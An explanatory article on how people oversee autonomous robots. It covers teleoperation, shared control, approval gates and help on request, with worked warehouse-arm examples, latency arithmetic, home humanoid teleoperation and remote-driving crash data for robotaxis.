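# Human oversight of autonomous robots: remote control, approval of AI-proposed actions, and help on request

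## The ways a person can share control with a robot

Human oversight of autonomous robots covers the ways people direct, check, correct and stop machines that sense their surroundings and move on their own. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues quote the international standard's definition of a robot, a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". The standard does not specify the degree, which can range from a person driving the robot by joystick to the robot operating with nobody watching.

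Remote control is older than present-day AI. Around 1945, Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, developed pairs of mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm outside a sealed cell, and linkages made the other repeat the movement inside. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, traces the idea from these arms to undersea vehicles and spacecraft. A person worked out the steps for all of these early machines. Many robots now run on AI systems that work out the steps themselves, so people instead approve proposals, answer questions, correct movements, or take the controls when those measures fail.

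### One torn carton, five arrangements

For example, a warehouse arm with cameras and a suction gripper might unload mixed cartons from a trailer onto a conveyor belt while its operator sits in an office some distance away. Halfway through the load, the arm reaches a carton with a torn top. If the gripper pulls on the torn panel, the panel may come off and the contents may spill onto the trailer floor. Two decisions are therefore needed, where this carton should go and how to hold it on the way.

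The oldest arrangement is *teleoperation*, in which a person directly commands the robot's motion from a distance, moment by moment. The operator watches the camera picture and moves a handheld controller, and the gripper follows. She decides both that the torn carton goes to a side table and exactly how the arm moves it there. Control begins when she takes the controls. If she stops, the arm receives no commands, so its designers must give it a *fallback state*, the safe condition that a robot reaches when no help arrives. For a driverless car, that might be a stop at the roadside. For the arm, standing still is suitable when the gripper is empty but less suitable when it is holding a torn carton. *Latency* also makes it harder for the operator to handle fragile things. It includes the delay between an event at the robot and her seeing it, and the delay between her command and its execution.

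In *shared control*, the software combines the person's commands with its own during the task. As the operator pushes the controller towards the torn carton, the software bends the path away from the trailer wall and tilts the gripper towards sound cardboard. The operator sets the goal, though some systems infer it from her first movements. Sharing begins when she takes hold of the controller and continues without pause. If she lets go, a cautious design stops the arm because it no longer has her input. Another design might finish the grasp alone, but engineers call this trading control rather than sharing it, because the machine has taken over completely.

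An *approval gate* is a point at which the robot may not proceed until a person accepts the proposed action. Here the software works out a grasp from the side and shows the operator a picture with the grasp marked and the text "move to the side table." She accepts or refuses. People set the overall goal of an empty trailer, but the software chose this smaller goal and the motion, and she can refuse either. A rule makes the software send the request whether or not anything looks odd, and the arm waits if she is away. The obvious worry is that after two hundred sensible proposals, she may accept the next one with hardly a look. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking *automation bias*.

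With help on request, the arm works alone until a measure of its uncertainty crosses a threshold, then asks the operator a question, such as whether a carton is fit for the belt. Her reply determines whether the carton goes to the belt or the side table, and the software plans the movement. This is *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. If no reply comes within a set time, the arm goes to its fallback state, or it may leave the torn carton and take the one beside it. An approval gate would send the operator every carton, whereas help on request sends only the doubtful ones, so she won't be asked about a torn carton that the software mistakes for a sound one.

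In the remaining arrangement, the robot acts autonomously and a person can stop it. The software chooses the carton, the destination and the motion, all under the standing goal of emptying the trailer. The operator watches the arm, possibly along with a dozen others, and has a stop button. Only she can start an exchange, so if she does nothing or is absent, the arm keeps running even when a carton is torn, whereas an arm that needed her approval would sit idle.

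An *intervention* is any human input that changes what the robot would otherwise have done, such as refusing an action at the approval gate or pressing the stop button. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the person assumes direct control. Researchers also distinguish *human-gated* arrangements, in which the person decides when human input begins, from *robot-gated* ones, in which the robot decides. Teleoperation and the stop button are human-gated, and help on request is robot-gated. The approval gate fits neither label well, because its designers decided in advance when human input occurs. A single robot arm can use several arrangements in one shift. For example, it may send the operator a question, and the operator may take direct control if the answer does not help.

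### Supervisory control

Approval, help on request and stoppable autonomy are all forms of *supervisory control*, an older and broader term for arrangements in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while the machine carries out the motion. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much to develop the idea. Delay was one reason for developing it. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly a time lag disturbs remote manipulation, and the same problem then appeared on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. Under supervisory control, a person could send the distant machine a goal and let it make the quick adjustments itself. Sheridan adds that this helps even without delay, because a machine may have to react faster than a distant person can to avoid hitting something or dropping what it holds. A robot would need to react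 that quickly if a carton slipped off its suction cup. He also notes that the supervised machine need not be far away.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions of a human supervisor: plan, teach, monitor, discover when the machine fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. A common five-function version does not list the fourth separately. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the five connect.

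Before the machine moves, the supervisor plans by finding out what the arm can do and setting goals and limits, such as keeping damaged cartons off the belt. The supervisor then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions it can follow. In the late 1970s, a group at MIT had a manipulator arm that an operator could teach with push-buttons. In one example program, the operator supplied every step for taking a nut off a bolt and the test for whether to repeat them. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the steps. Otherwise, the program ended and returned control to the operator.

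The supervisor then monitors the robot, which is more work than it sounds. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares supervisory control to working through a talented assistant, and points out that the supervisor must estimate the state of the system before she can decide whether the assistant needs her. When she looks up from other work, she has to establish which carton the arm is holding and whether the tear matters. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, describe such jobs in chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft, where the operator must take in a great deal of information fast and a single decision can carry very large costs.

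If something is wrong, she intervenes. She may revise the instructions, which returns her to teaching, or take more direct control. Once the job is done satisfactorily, she learns from it. For example, if she notices that the torn cartons all came from the bottom row, under the heaviest goods, she can plan for torn cartons there next time. The process therefore has two loops, a short one from intervening back to teaching and a long one from intervening through learning back to planning.

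The scheme rests on an assumption that now looks shaky. Park and colleagues observe that Sheridan had in mind mostly machines that executed goals or instructions people had specified, like the nut program. An AI agent determines far more of how the job is done. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI systems that write software, and identified seven stages instead of five: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). Teaching now comes after the review instead of before the work. The study involved no robots, and its pattern probably carries over only in part. A developer can review a finished change and discard it, but reviewing a robot's work after it spills a carton is too late to prevent the spill.

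### Levels of automation, and why one number is not enough

A second tool from the same period is a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and proposed ten levels at which a person and a computer might divide a decision. The levels are best known in the slightly revised wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, with the torn carton filled in:

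| Level | What the computer does | With the torn carton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks the grasp and drives the arm |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every grasp the arm could reach |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen marks the side grasp |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The arm waits for a yes |
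| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The arm lifts after ten seconds unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm lifts, and a report appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The report appears if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | The software sends a report only for some cartons |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No report, and no way to object |

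If the operator is away from her desk, the robot waits for her approval at level 5 but goes ahead without it at level 6. Other arrangements do not fit the scale well. Shared control has no obvious level because both parties act at the same time. Help on request covers several levels because the arm may run at level 7 for sound cartons and drop to level 3 for the torn one.

A more serious problem with giving a robot one level is that it hides which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four kinds of function that designers can automate, each to its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The carton arm, for example, could be built in two ways. In the first, software finds the cartons in the camera picture and flags damage, the operator chooses what to do with each damaged carton, and the arm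 does it. In the second, the cameras cannot tell one brown carton from the next, so the operator outlines each carton on her screen and marks any tear, and a fixed rule then decides where the carton goes. On a single scale, both arms would fall somewhere in the middle. But the first operator depends on the software to notice a tear, and if it misses one, she never gets to decide what happens to that carton. The second operator sees the tear herself but can do nothing about a bad rule. The separate levels are needed to work out what each operator will miss, because automating a function changes the person's work as well as reducing it.

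Adding automation often doesn't reduce the person's control, although a single scale also implies that it always does. For example, software that stops the gripper from crushing cardboard adds automation, but the operator can still choose the carton and its destination as freely as before.

Some human-factors researchers doubt even the finer model. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions may not match what is observed in practice. This is a good reason to use the levels to describe a design, but to be cautious about using them to predict how well its operator will perform.

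### Three layers of software, and where a person enters

A current robot's software can be pictured as three layers, though this is a simplification and some robots leave out the top one. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and found that designers connect the model to the robot in widely varying ways. But the parts are recognisable enough that *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey of AI for machines by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers agents, movement models and safety control under separate headings.

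The top level is an *AI agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, here by calling the robot's skills. It plans in language, so if told to empty the trailer and keep damaged goods off the belt, it might produce: "Inspect the next carton. The top is torn. Pick it up from the side. Place it on the side table."

The middle layer turns each step into movement. It may use separately built skills, such as "pick" and "place", or one *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Such a model is one kind of *policy*, a rule, usually a trained network, that determines a robot's next action from what it senses. The agent may spend seconds on a step, while the policy issues new movement commands many times a second.

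A conventional safety layer that doesn't use language runs underneath. It limits speed and force, and it stops the arm if a command would exceed those limits. It has no information about cartons, so it wouldn't stop a slow, gentle lift that tips a dozen jars out of a carton's torn top.

Sheridan described a two-part version of this in 1984. One computer communicated with the person in human-oriented language, and one or more others ran the task, over a link with limited bandwidth or a time delay. The first computer helped the supervisor plan. The agent in the modern stack can produce the whole plan, so the person can now intervene at several points.

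At the agent's layer, the operator uses words to set the goal, edit the list of steps, approve a step or answer a question, and she can do this over a slow connection. But approving an instruction such as "Pick it up from the side" leaves the path and the grip to the policy, which may still press on the tear. At the middle layer, she can adjust the movement itself by clicking on the spot where the gripper should hold or nudging the arm during the lift, or she can take over completely. Engineers can also record her corrections and use them to train the policy.

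People do most of their work on the safety layer in advance, when they set its limits. During the shift, all they can still do at this layer is use the emergency stop. In a sound design, the limits also apply to the operator, so if she takes over and moves the controller too fast, the arm still moves no faster than the limits allow.

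## Direct remote control and the tasks that still need it

In direct remote control, a person decides every movement the robot makes. This is not necessarily the safest form of oversight, because the operator sees a slightly delayed picture that leaves a lot out, and her commands also reach the robot late. Teleoperation therefore makes sense only for tasks where a person with a poorer view still does better than the robot's own software, and where giving the software advice would not be enough.

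### From the camera to the motors and back

Suppose the warehouse operator takes over the arm to lift the torn carton herself. If the camera takes thirty pictures a second, up to 33 milliseconds (ms) may pass before it records a sudden slip. It also records only what is in front of it. Someone in the trailer could lean over to look behind the carton, but the operator can look there only if she can move the camera or the arm has a second camera.

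A processor on the robot then compresses the video, since raw video would overwhelm most wireless links. Compression takes time and tends to blur fine texture, so the operator may miss a tear in brown cardboard. The network adds a delay that varies from moment to moment. When data go missing, the receiving computer has to wait for them or show a damaged picture. It often holds back a few frames to keep the video smooth, so the operator sees every frame later.

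On an ordinary screen the operator also loses stereo depth, so she has to judge the gap between gripper and carton from shadows and relative size. A headset fed by a pair of cameras restores much of this depth. She then has to notice the slip, decide what to do and move her hand, which can easily take a second and is often the longest stage. Her command travels back as a few numbers, far less data than the video, and the motors need a little more time to change the arm's speed. She can't feel the carton's weight shift unless engineers add force sensors and a controller that pushes back.

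*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives delays for real fleets, based on questions to seven American companies that run driverless vehicles. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. At Motional, information took 300 ms to get from the car to the staff member but only 80 ms to get back, as one would expect if video makes up most of the data. Waymo gave 150 ms for its staff in the United States and 250 ms for its staff overseas, some of whom work in the Philippines. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so the roughly 11,000 km between the Philippines and California adds about 55 ms of one-way delay that better equipment could not remove.

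These figures are for remote assistance, which tolerates more delay because the car drives itself. Tesla, whose staff may take direct control, gave Markey no latency figure.

The effect of a delay depends on speed. A vehicle at 10 mph moves about 4.5 metres a second, so if the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the vehicle is already about 1.3 metres beyond where the operator sees it. At 2 mph the error is only about 0.27 metres. For the complete loop, Motional's two figures add up to 0.38 seconds, and we assume the driver needs one second to react. If a child steps out, 1.38 seconds pass before the brakes receive the command. At 10 mph the car travels about 6.2 metres in that time, 1.7 of them because of the link. At 2 mph it travels 1.2 metres, 0.34 of them because of the link. Slowing down is by far the easiest remedy for latency, though it also limits the uses of remote driving.

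### What delay does to driving and to handling objects

In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues put 28 people in a driving simulator and delayed what they saw and did. Driving became worse at a delay of about 300 ms, and the drivers grew less confident in remote driving as the study went on. Varying the delay did not consistently make driving worse. Markey's office cites this work for the claim that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That goes a little further than the experiment, which found poorer driving in a simulator but did not measure crashes on a road. The company figures are also easy to misread against this result. A remote driver waits for the picture and then for her command to arrive, so a delay of 150 ms in each direction adds up to 300 ms.

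Delay makes steering difficult because people correct their movements by watching the result. If a remote driver turns the wheel and the video does not change right away, she may turn it further. The car then responds to both turns and swings too far, and her next correction is also based on delayed video.

People who handle objects remotely have a way round this. In experiments at MIT, which he published in 1965, William Ferrell had people work a simple manipulator through delays of up to about three seconds. They settled into a *move-and-wait* strategy: make a small movement, stop until the picture has caught up, then make the next one. They could still do accurate work, but it took much longer. The time for a task is roughly

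*time with the delay = time without it + number of waits × round-trip delay*

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, not counting equipment delays. If an operator has to wait for a response 20 times during a job, this adds 52 seconds, which is tedious but workable. Soviet crews on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers across the Moon in the 1970s, the second for about 39 km. A rover travelling at 1 km an hour moves about 0.7 metres during the signal's round trip. When Mars is closest to Earth, the round trip takes about six minutes and the same 20 waits would add two hours, so Mars rovers receive their instructions in batches.

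Move-and-wait works only if nothing changes during the wait. A bolt on a lunar lander will stay where it is, but a carton slipping off its suction cup will be on the floor before the operator sees it move. The nearest equivalent for a car in traffic is to stop, which remote drivers can do only where it is safe.

### When the robot lacks the skill

Engineers and companies give five main reasons for still keeping direct control. The AI may offer no workable action, there may be no training data for the task, the task may need fine contact, a qualified person may have to perform it, or a stuck robot may have to be moved.

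The argument that the AI offers no workable action covers two situations. The robot may be able to make the right movement but not know that it is the right one, or it may be unable to make the movement at all. If the carton arm can lift from the side and is only unsure whether this carton is damaged, one word from the operator is enough. If it has never learned to lift from the side, that word doesn't help, and a person has to supply the movement.

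Home robots are mostly in the second position. 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, with remote operation as part of the product. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how it works. NEO normally runs on 1X's own AI model, Redwood, which controls its walking and its hands together. If the robot hasn't learned a job, the owner can schedule a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode. An employee in the United States puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and guides it through the work. The employee can connect only after the owner has booked the session and admitted them by voice or by phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. Owners can also use a headset to control NEO themselves from anywhere.

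According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the employee can hear the home as well as see it, and the owner can end a session at any time. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the kitchen table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it.

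The human operators are not especially quick. In one early press trial, with a person controlling all of its movements, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Direct control makes up for the robot's missing skill, but the operator is still limited by its body and cameras. It is harder to establish how much NEO can do alone. BGR estimates that it can manage only very basic tasks, such as opening a door, and that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. By autumn 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* rightly treats the promised US deliveries in 2026 as company plans, not evidence of widespread use.

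Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, published some contrary evidence in September 2026. It tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that the robot had never been in. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and it completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot also recovered from some mistakes without direct human intervention. These are the company's own figures, and nobody independent has reviewed them.

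Even if the 56% holds up, the robot failed to finish nearly half of its trials. When it fails to make a bed, a person has to finish the job, either on the spot or by controlling the robot remotely. But a robot in an unfamiliar home now seems able to do a growing list of chores about half the time, so a person might do better to step in only for the part where it fails.

The argument for direct remote control is weaker still for repetitive factory work. BMW says an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at its South Carolina plant in 2025, or about 72 parts an hour. The robot worked behind extra safety barriers, placing the same kinds of part for welding. Such a narrow job leaves few surprises for a remote operator to handle, but the figures don't include how often people stepped in.

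### Tasks without training data

A robot's policy usually learns from recordings of the task, but for many tasks no recordings exist. A person can make them by controlling the robot through the task. 1X collects such recordings in its Expert Mode sessions, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes. Sharing is optional, and 1X promises that the robot works without it. BGR reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree similarly tells its customers that most tasks will need teleoperation while the robots learn.

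On this argument, the data collected through teleoperation should make teleoperation unnecessary, at least for common chores. Figure's results suggest that recordings of people can replace some of the recordings of robots. When the company first trained its model on Index, a collection of recordings of human behaviour, success in unfamiliar homes rose from 9% to 56%, with the task-specific data held constant. The robots had still been trained on these particular tasks in other places, so the test shows that a skill can carry over to a new home, but not that a robot can carry out a new task.

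In disaster response, a lack of training data will probably remain a good reason for direct control. In 2024, staff at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan used a long telescopic device to bring out less than a gram of melted fuel. Nobody had a set of earlier successes to train a policy on, and jobs like this may not recur often enough to produce one. A mistake could also be very hard to fix. The operation depended so much on remote viewing that staff had to suspend it in September when cameras at the tip of the device stopped sending pictures.

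The same incident illustrates why direct control can't be the only arrangement in a disaster. Radiation, rubble and thick walls disrupt the data link as well as damaging the robot. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by a US defence research agency, the organisers cut the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time once the robots were indoors. A team steering every joint by hand would have had a robot standing idle for much of its run. Most teams needed software that could at least finish a movement alone after a person had chosen it.

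### Work that depends on touch

People are very good at tasks such as threading a nut or picking soft fruit, where they adjust their grip by feel. This skill is hard to use through a robot, because feel is one of the first things a remote link removes and it is difficult to restore. If a controller pushes back against the operator's hand with the force measured at the gripper, any delay makes the push arrive late. The operator presses against a surface, feels nothing and presses harder. Then she feels the full force and pulls away, and the gripper follows her hand backwards. The hand and the gripper can end up shaking against each other, and designers usually have to weaken or slow the force signal to prevent this.

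A hand that reacts locally avoids this problem. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) describes new hands for NEO that measure pressure, the point of contact, sideways force and the beginnings of a slip. When a grape starts to slide, the hand can switch from pinching it to supporting it from below without squeezing harder. No remote operator could do this in time over a slow link. However, the article also reports *WIRED*'s finding that engineers had programmed some of the movements in 1X's demonstrations in advance or controlled them remotely. These demonstrations included screwing in a light bulb and assembling Lego. So the hand now has the sensing that would make human control unnecessary, but the AI does not yet use it well enough for all of these tasks.

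Robotic surgery gives much better evidence that direct control can work for tasks that need fine contact. The surgeon normally sits at a console in the operating room and controls the instruments moment by moment. The link is a few metres long, so delay is small. For many years the most widely used surgical robots gave little or no sense of touch, and surgeons learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. A magnified 3D view made up for much of the missing sense of touch.

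Surgeons can do this over much greater distances if the link is good enough. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux and colleagues used a console in New York to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, over a dedicated fibre connection with an average delay of about 155 ms. A second surgical team stood by at the patient's side. The operation shows that contact work is possible despite a delay when the target keeps fairly still and someone on the spot can take over. However, one operation can't establish a safe limit for delay, and unlike a driver at speed, a surgeon can pause.

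It is less certain than it was that surgery will continue to need a person's hands. In 2025, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot called SRT-H had carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal by itself, succeeding on all eight gallbladders tested. The gallbladders came from pigs and were no longer in a living body, so the test left out much of what makes surgery hard, including bleeding and tissue that moves with breathing. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a trained policy cannot, in principle, handle tasks that require fine contact.

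### When a qualified person has to do it

Even if a surgical robot became as good as a surgeon, patients, hospitals and regulators might still want a surgeon to operate, because a surgeon holds a licence and can answer for the result. This reason for teleoperation does not depend on any weakness in the AI, so better models won't remove it. Direct control also lets a specialist treat a patient who could not reach her.

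The qualified person may not have to move the instruments herself. A surgeon who approves each cut is also using her judgment and taking responsibility, and she may have more attention for the decision if software holds the instrument steady. A rule that a surgeon must perform the operation requires direct control, but if the purpose is for a surgeon to make the decisions, having her approve each action could be enough, provided she checks what she approves.

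Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that the driverless truck company Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants. They use their knowledge of roads to advise the truck, but the system is designed so that they cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Tesla also wants experienced drivers as remote staff and requires them to have held a US driving licence for at least three years, but it allows them to drive the vehicle remotely.

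### Moving a stuck car

A driverless car that stops in a dead end may be in a safe condition but still block a fire engine or strand a passenger. Someone could travel to the car and drive it away, but a remote driver could move it immediately. Tesla gives this as its reason for allowing direct control.

Tesla set out its rules for remote staff in a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026. Staff can connect only after a car or rider requests help. They can then give advice, change the car's route or send a short, slow "nudge" forwards or backwards, with direct control as a last resort. They may take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a stricter rule that direct input must begin from a standstill. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before accepting a command.

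These limits are sensible given the arithmetic above. Because the car starts from a standstill, operators don't have to take over a moving car while working out where it is. But at 10 mph, the car travels well over a metre during a 0.3-second delay, which is a lot beside a fence.

By autumn 2026 Tesla had reported five collisions that happened while a remote operator was driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to file crash reports, which it publishes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three collisions, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* repeats Electrek's later count, which includes the two from August. The last column is calculated from the reported speed and does not measure Tesla's latency.

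| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | 1.07 m |
| January 2026, Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | 1.21 m |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 0.27 m |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | about 0.4 mph | 0.05 m |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | about 1 mph | 0.13 m |

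Nobody was hurt in any of the collisions. In both of the faster ones, the car carried a safety monitor and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor, a Tesla employee, could therefore see the fence or barricade directly, but the car still hit it. In the July case, the remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove the car up the kerb.

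Latency could have contributed at 8 or 9 mph, but it is a poor explanation for the Dallas collision, where the car would have moved only about five centimetres in 0.3 seconds. The car was between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and an operator who could not judge the gap from the camera picture would have hit the SUV however fast the link was. In Houston the stump was hidden, and a driver in the car might have missed it too. The reports do not establish causes, but if poor depth perception and a limited field of view were to blame, a faster network would not have prevented the slow collisions, though sensors that stop the car before contact might have.

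Other companies handle stuck vehicles without remote driving. Aurora, May Mobility and Nuro told Markey that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Waymo's staff also advise rather than drive, with one exception. According to Electrek, a specially trained employee can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo says it has never used this function outside training. That weakens the claim that a large fleet needs remote drivers, although it doesn't show which policy works better. A comparison would also have to consider how long stranded cars wait for someone to fetch them, and what they block in the meantime.

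### Why the five collisions give no crash rate

Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because companies file these reports only about crashes. When an operator backs a car out of a dead end without touching anything, the company files no report. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt, mașinile*, a Romanian article on the same data, rightly cautions that five known collisions do not mean that all takeovers end in one.

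Tesla has not disclosed how many times its staff have taken over, so the rate of collisions per takeover is unknown. One takeover in ten would have ended in a reported collision if staff had taken over 50 times, but only one in 10,000 if they had taken over 50,000 times. The public data fit either rate, though the first would be alarming and the second might be quite good. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. In its letter, Tesla also did not answer his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although the two faster collisions had already happened when the company sent it.

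NHTSA's data doesn't supply the missing information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to submit their fleet size or distance driven. The collision count may also be incomplete, because minor crashes count only above a threshold of property damage. An operator could therefore scrape a wall without producing a report. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, as Tesla did for all of its reports until May 2026.

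Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that two of the five reports do not record a remote operator in the field meant for it and mention remote driving only in the description. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. The same analysis found no description of a remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

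By that count, in November 2026, Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports, and the number with a remote driver was still five. Three of those five had happened since the company began removing safety monitors in January, a period in which its driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles. That is about one collision under remote control for every 650,000 miles, but the figure is a poor measure of the safety of remote driving, because the software drove nearly all of those miles. Comparing the operators with the software on ordinary streets would also be unfair, because operators mostly take over in alleys, on dead-end roads and between parked trucks, after the software has failed to find a way through.

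## Combining the operator's commands with the AI's

When an operator takes direct control of a robot, she also takes on parts of the movement that the software could have done well, such as keeping the gripper level and clear of the trailer wall. Shared control lets the software keep doing those parts while she steers. The software infers what she is trying to do, then adds a certain amount of help.

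### Inferring the goal from a joystick

Suppose the carton arm faces two cartons, and the operator pushes the joystick to the left. She probably wants the left carton, though she might be steering round something on her way to the right one. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability. It needs a *prior* for each carton, the probability that she wanted it before she touched the joystick, and a *likelihood*, the probability that she would make this movement if she did want that carton:

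*P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) ÷ the sum of that product over all goals*

Say the priors are 0.5 each, and the movement has a likelihood of 0.6 if the operator wants the left carton and 0.15 if she wants the right one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.3 and 0.075, so the probability that she wants the left carton is 0.3 ÷ 0.375 = 0.8. A second movement with the same likelihoods raises it to 0.94.

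The prior can matter as much as the movement. If the right carton is torn, and operators have chosen the torn carton nine times out of ten, the same push to the left gives the left carton a probability of only 0.31. A second push to the left would raise it to 0.64.

The likelihoods need a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people roughly follow low-cost routes, so the probability of a route falls exponentially as its cost rises. With a simple enough cost, the likelihood then depends on how far she has gone out of her way:

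*likelihood ∝ exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal))*

For example, suppose the cost is distance in units of 10 cm. If her route so far adds 2 cm to the shortest path to the left carton and 16 cm to the shortest path to the right one, the two values are about 0.82 and 0.20, a ratio of four to one, as above. The designers choose the unit based on how accurately they expect people to steer. With a unit of 20 cm, the same route would favour the left carton by only two to one.

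A cruder method is to choose the carton nearest the gripper. This ignores where the gripper came from, so it chooses the wrong carton whenever the operator has to pass one carton to reach another.

### Blending the two commands

Once the software has a likely goal, it can calculate its own command for reaching it. The simplest way to combine this with the operator's command is a weighted average:

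*u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_robot*

Here *u* is the command the arm carries out, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the software does. If the operator pushes forward but drifts right at 4 cm a second, and the software's command is straight ahead, an *a* of 0.5 cuts the drift to 2 cm a second and an *a* of 0.75 cuts it to 1 cm a second.

Dragan and Srinivasa call this *policy blending* and show that it covers many older kinds of assistance, including systems that push the robot away from obstacles, hold a tool near a set path, or complete the grasp once the hand is close to the object. These systems differ in how they calculate the software's command and how they set *a*.

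Dragan and Srinivasa propose that *a* should rise with the software's confidence in its prediction. The confidence could be the predicted goal's probability, or a simpler measure based on distance. A distance-based confidence could be zero when the gripper is 40 cm or more from the predicted carton, 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. Designers still have to choose how much help to give at each level of confidence. *Timid* assistance stays small even at high confidence, while *aggressive* assistance is large even at low confidence. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they conclude from a user study that the amount of help should also depend on confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

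Averaging the operator's movement with the software's can produce a bad movement even when both are good. If the operator steers to the left of a post and the software's path goes to the right, an equal blend sends the robot straight at the post. One way to avoid this is to combine the operator's and the software's goals instead of their movements, and have the software plan a single safe path to the combined goal.

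### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending also wastes time early on. While the two cartons are equally likely, confidence is low, so *a* is near zero and the operator gets almost no help, even though some movements would be useful whichever carton she wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, therefore treat the goal as unknown and look for the movement with the lowest expected cost across all possible goals.

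To find the best movement exactly, the software would have to plan for every way the operator's later commands could change each goal's probability, which takes far too much computation. *Hindsight optimisation* instead assumes that the goal will become known straight after the next movement. The software then only has to work out the remaining cost to each goal and weight it by that goal's probability.

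Suppose each carton is 40 cm ahead of the gripper, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so both are 50 cm away. The arm is about to move 10 cm:

| Movement | Left to go, left carton | Left to go, right carton | Expected, at 0.5 each | Expected, at 0.8 for the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Towards the left carton | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm | 41.6 cm |

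If the operator is equally likely to want either carton, it is better for the arm to go straight ahead, and it can start before it is clear which one the operator wants. If the probability that the operator wants the left carton is 0.8, as in the joystick example, it is better to head for that carton.

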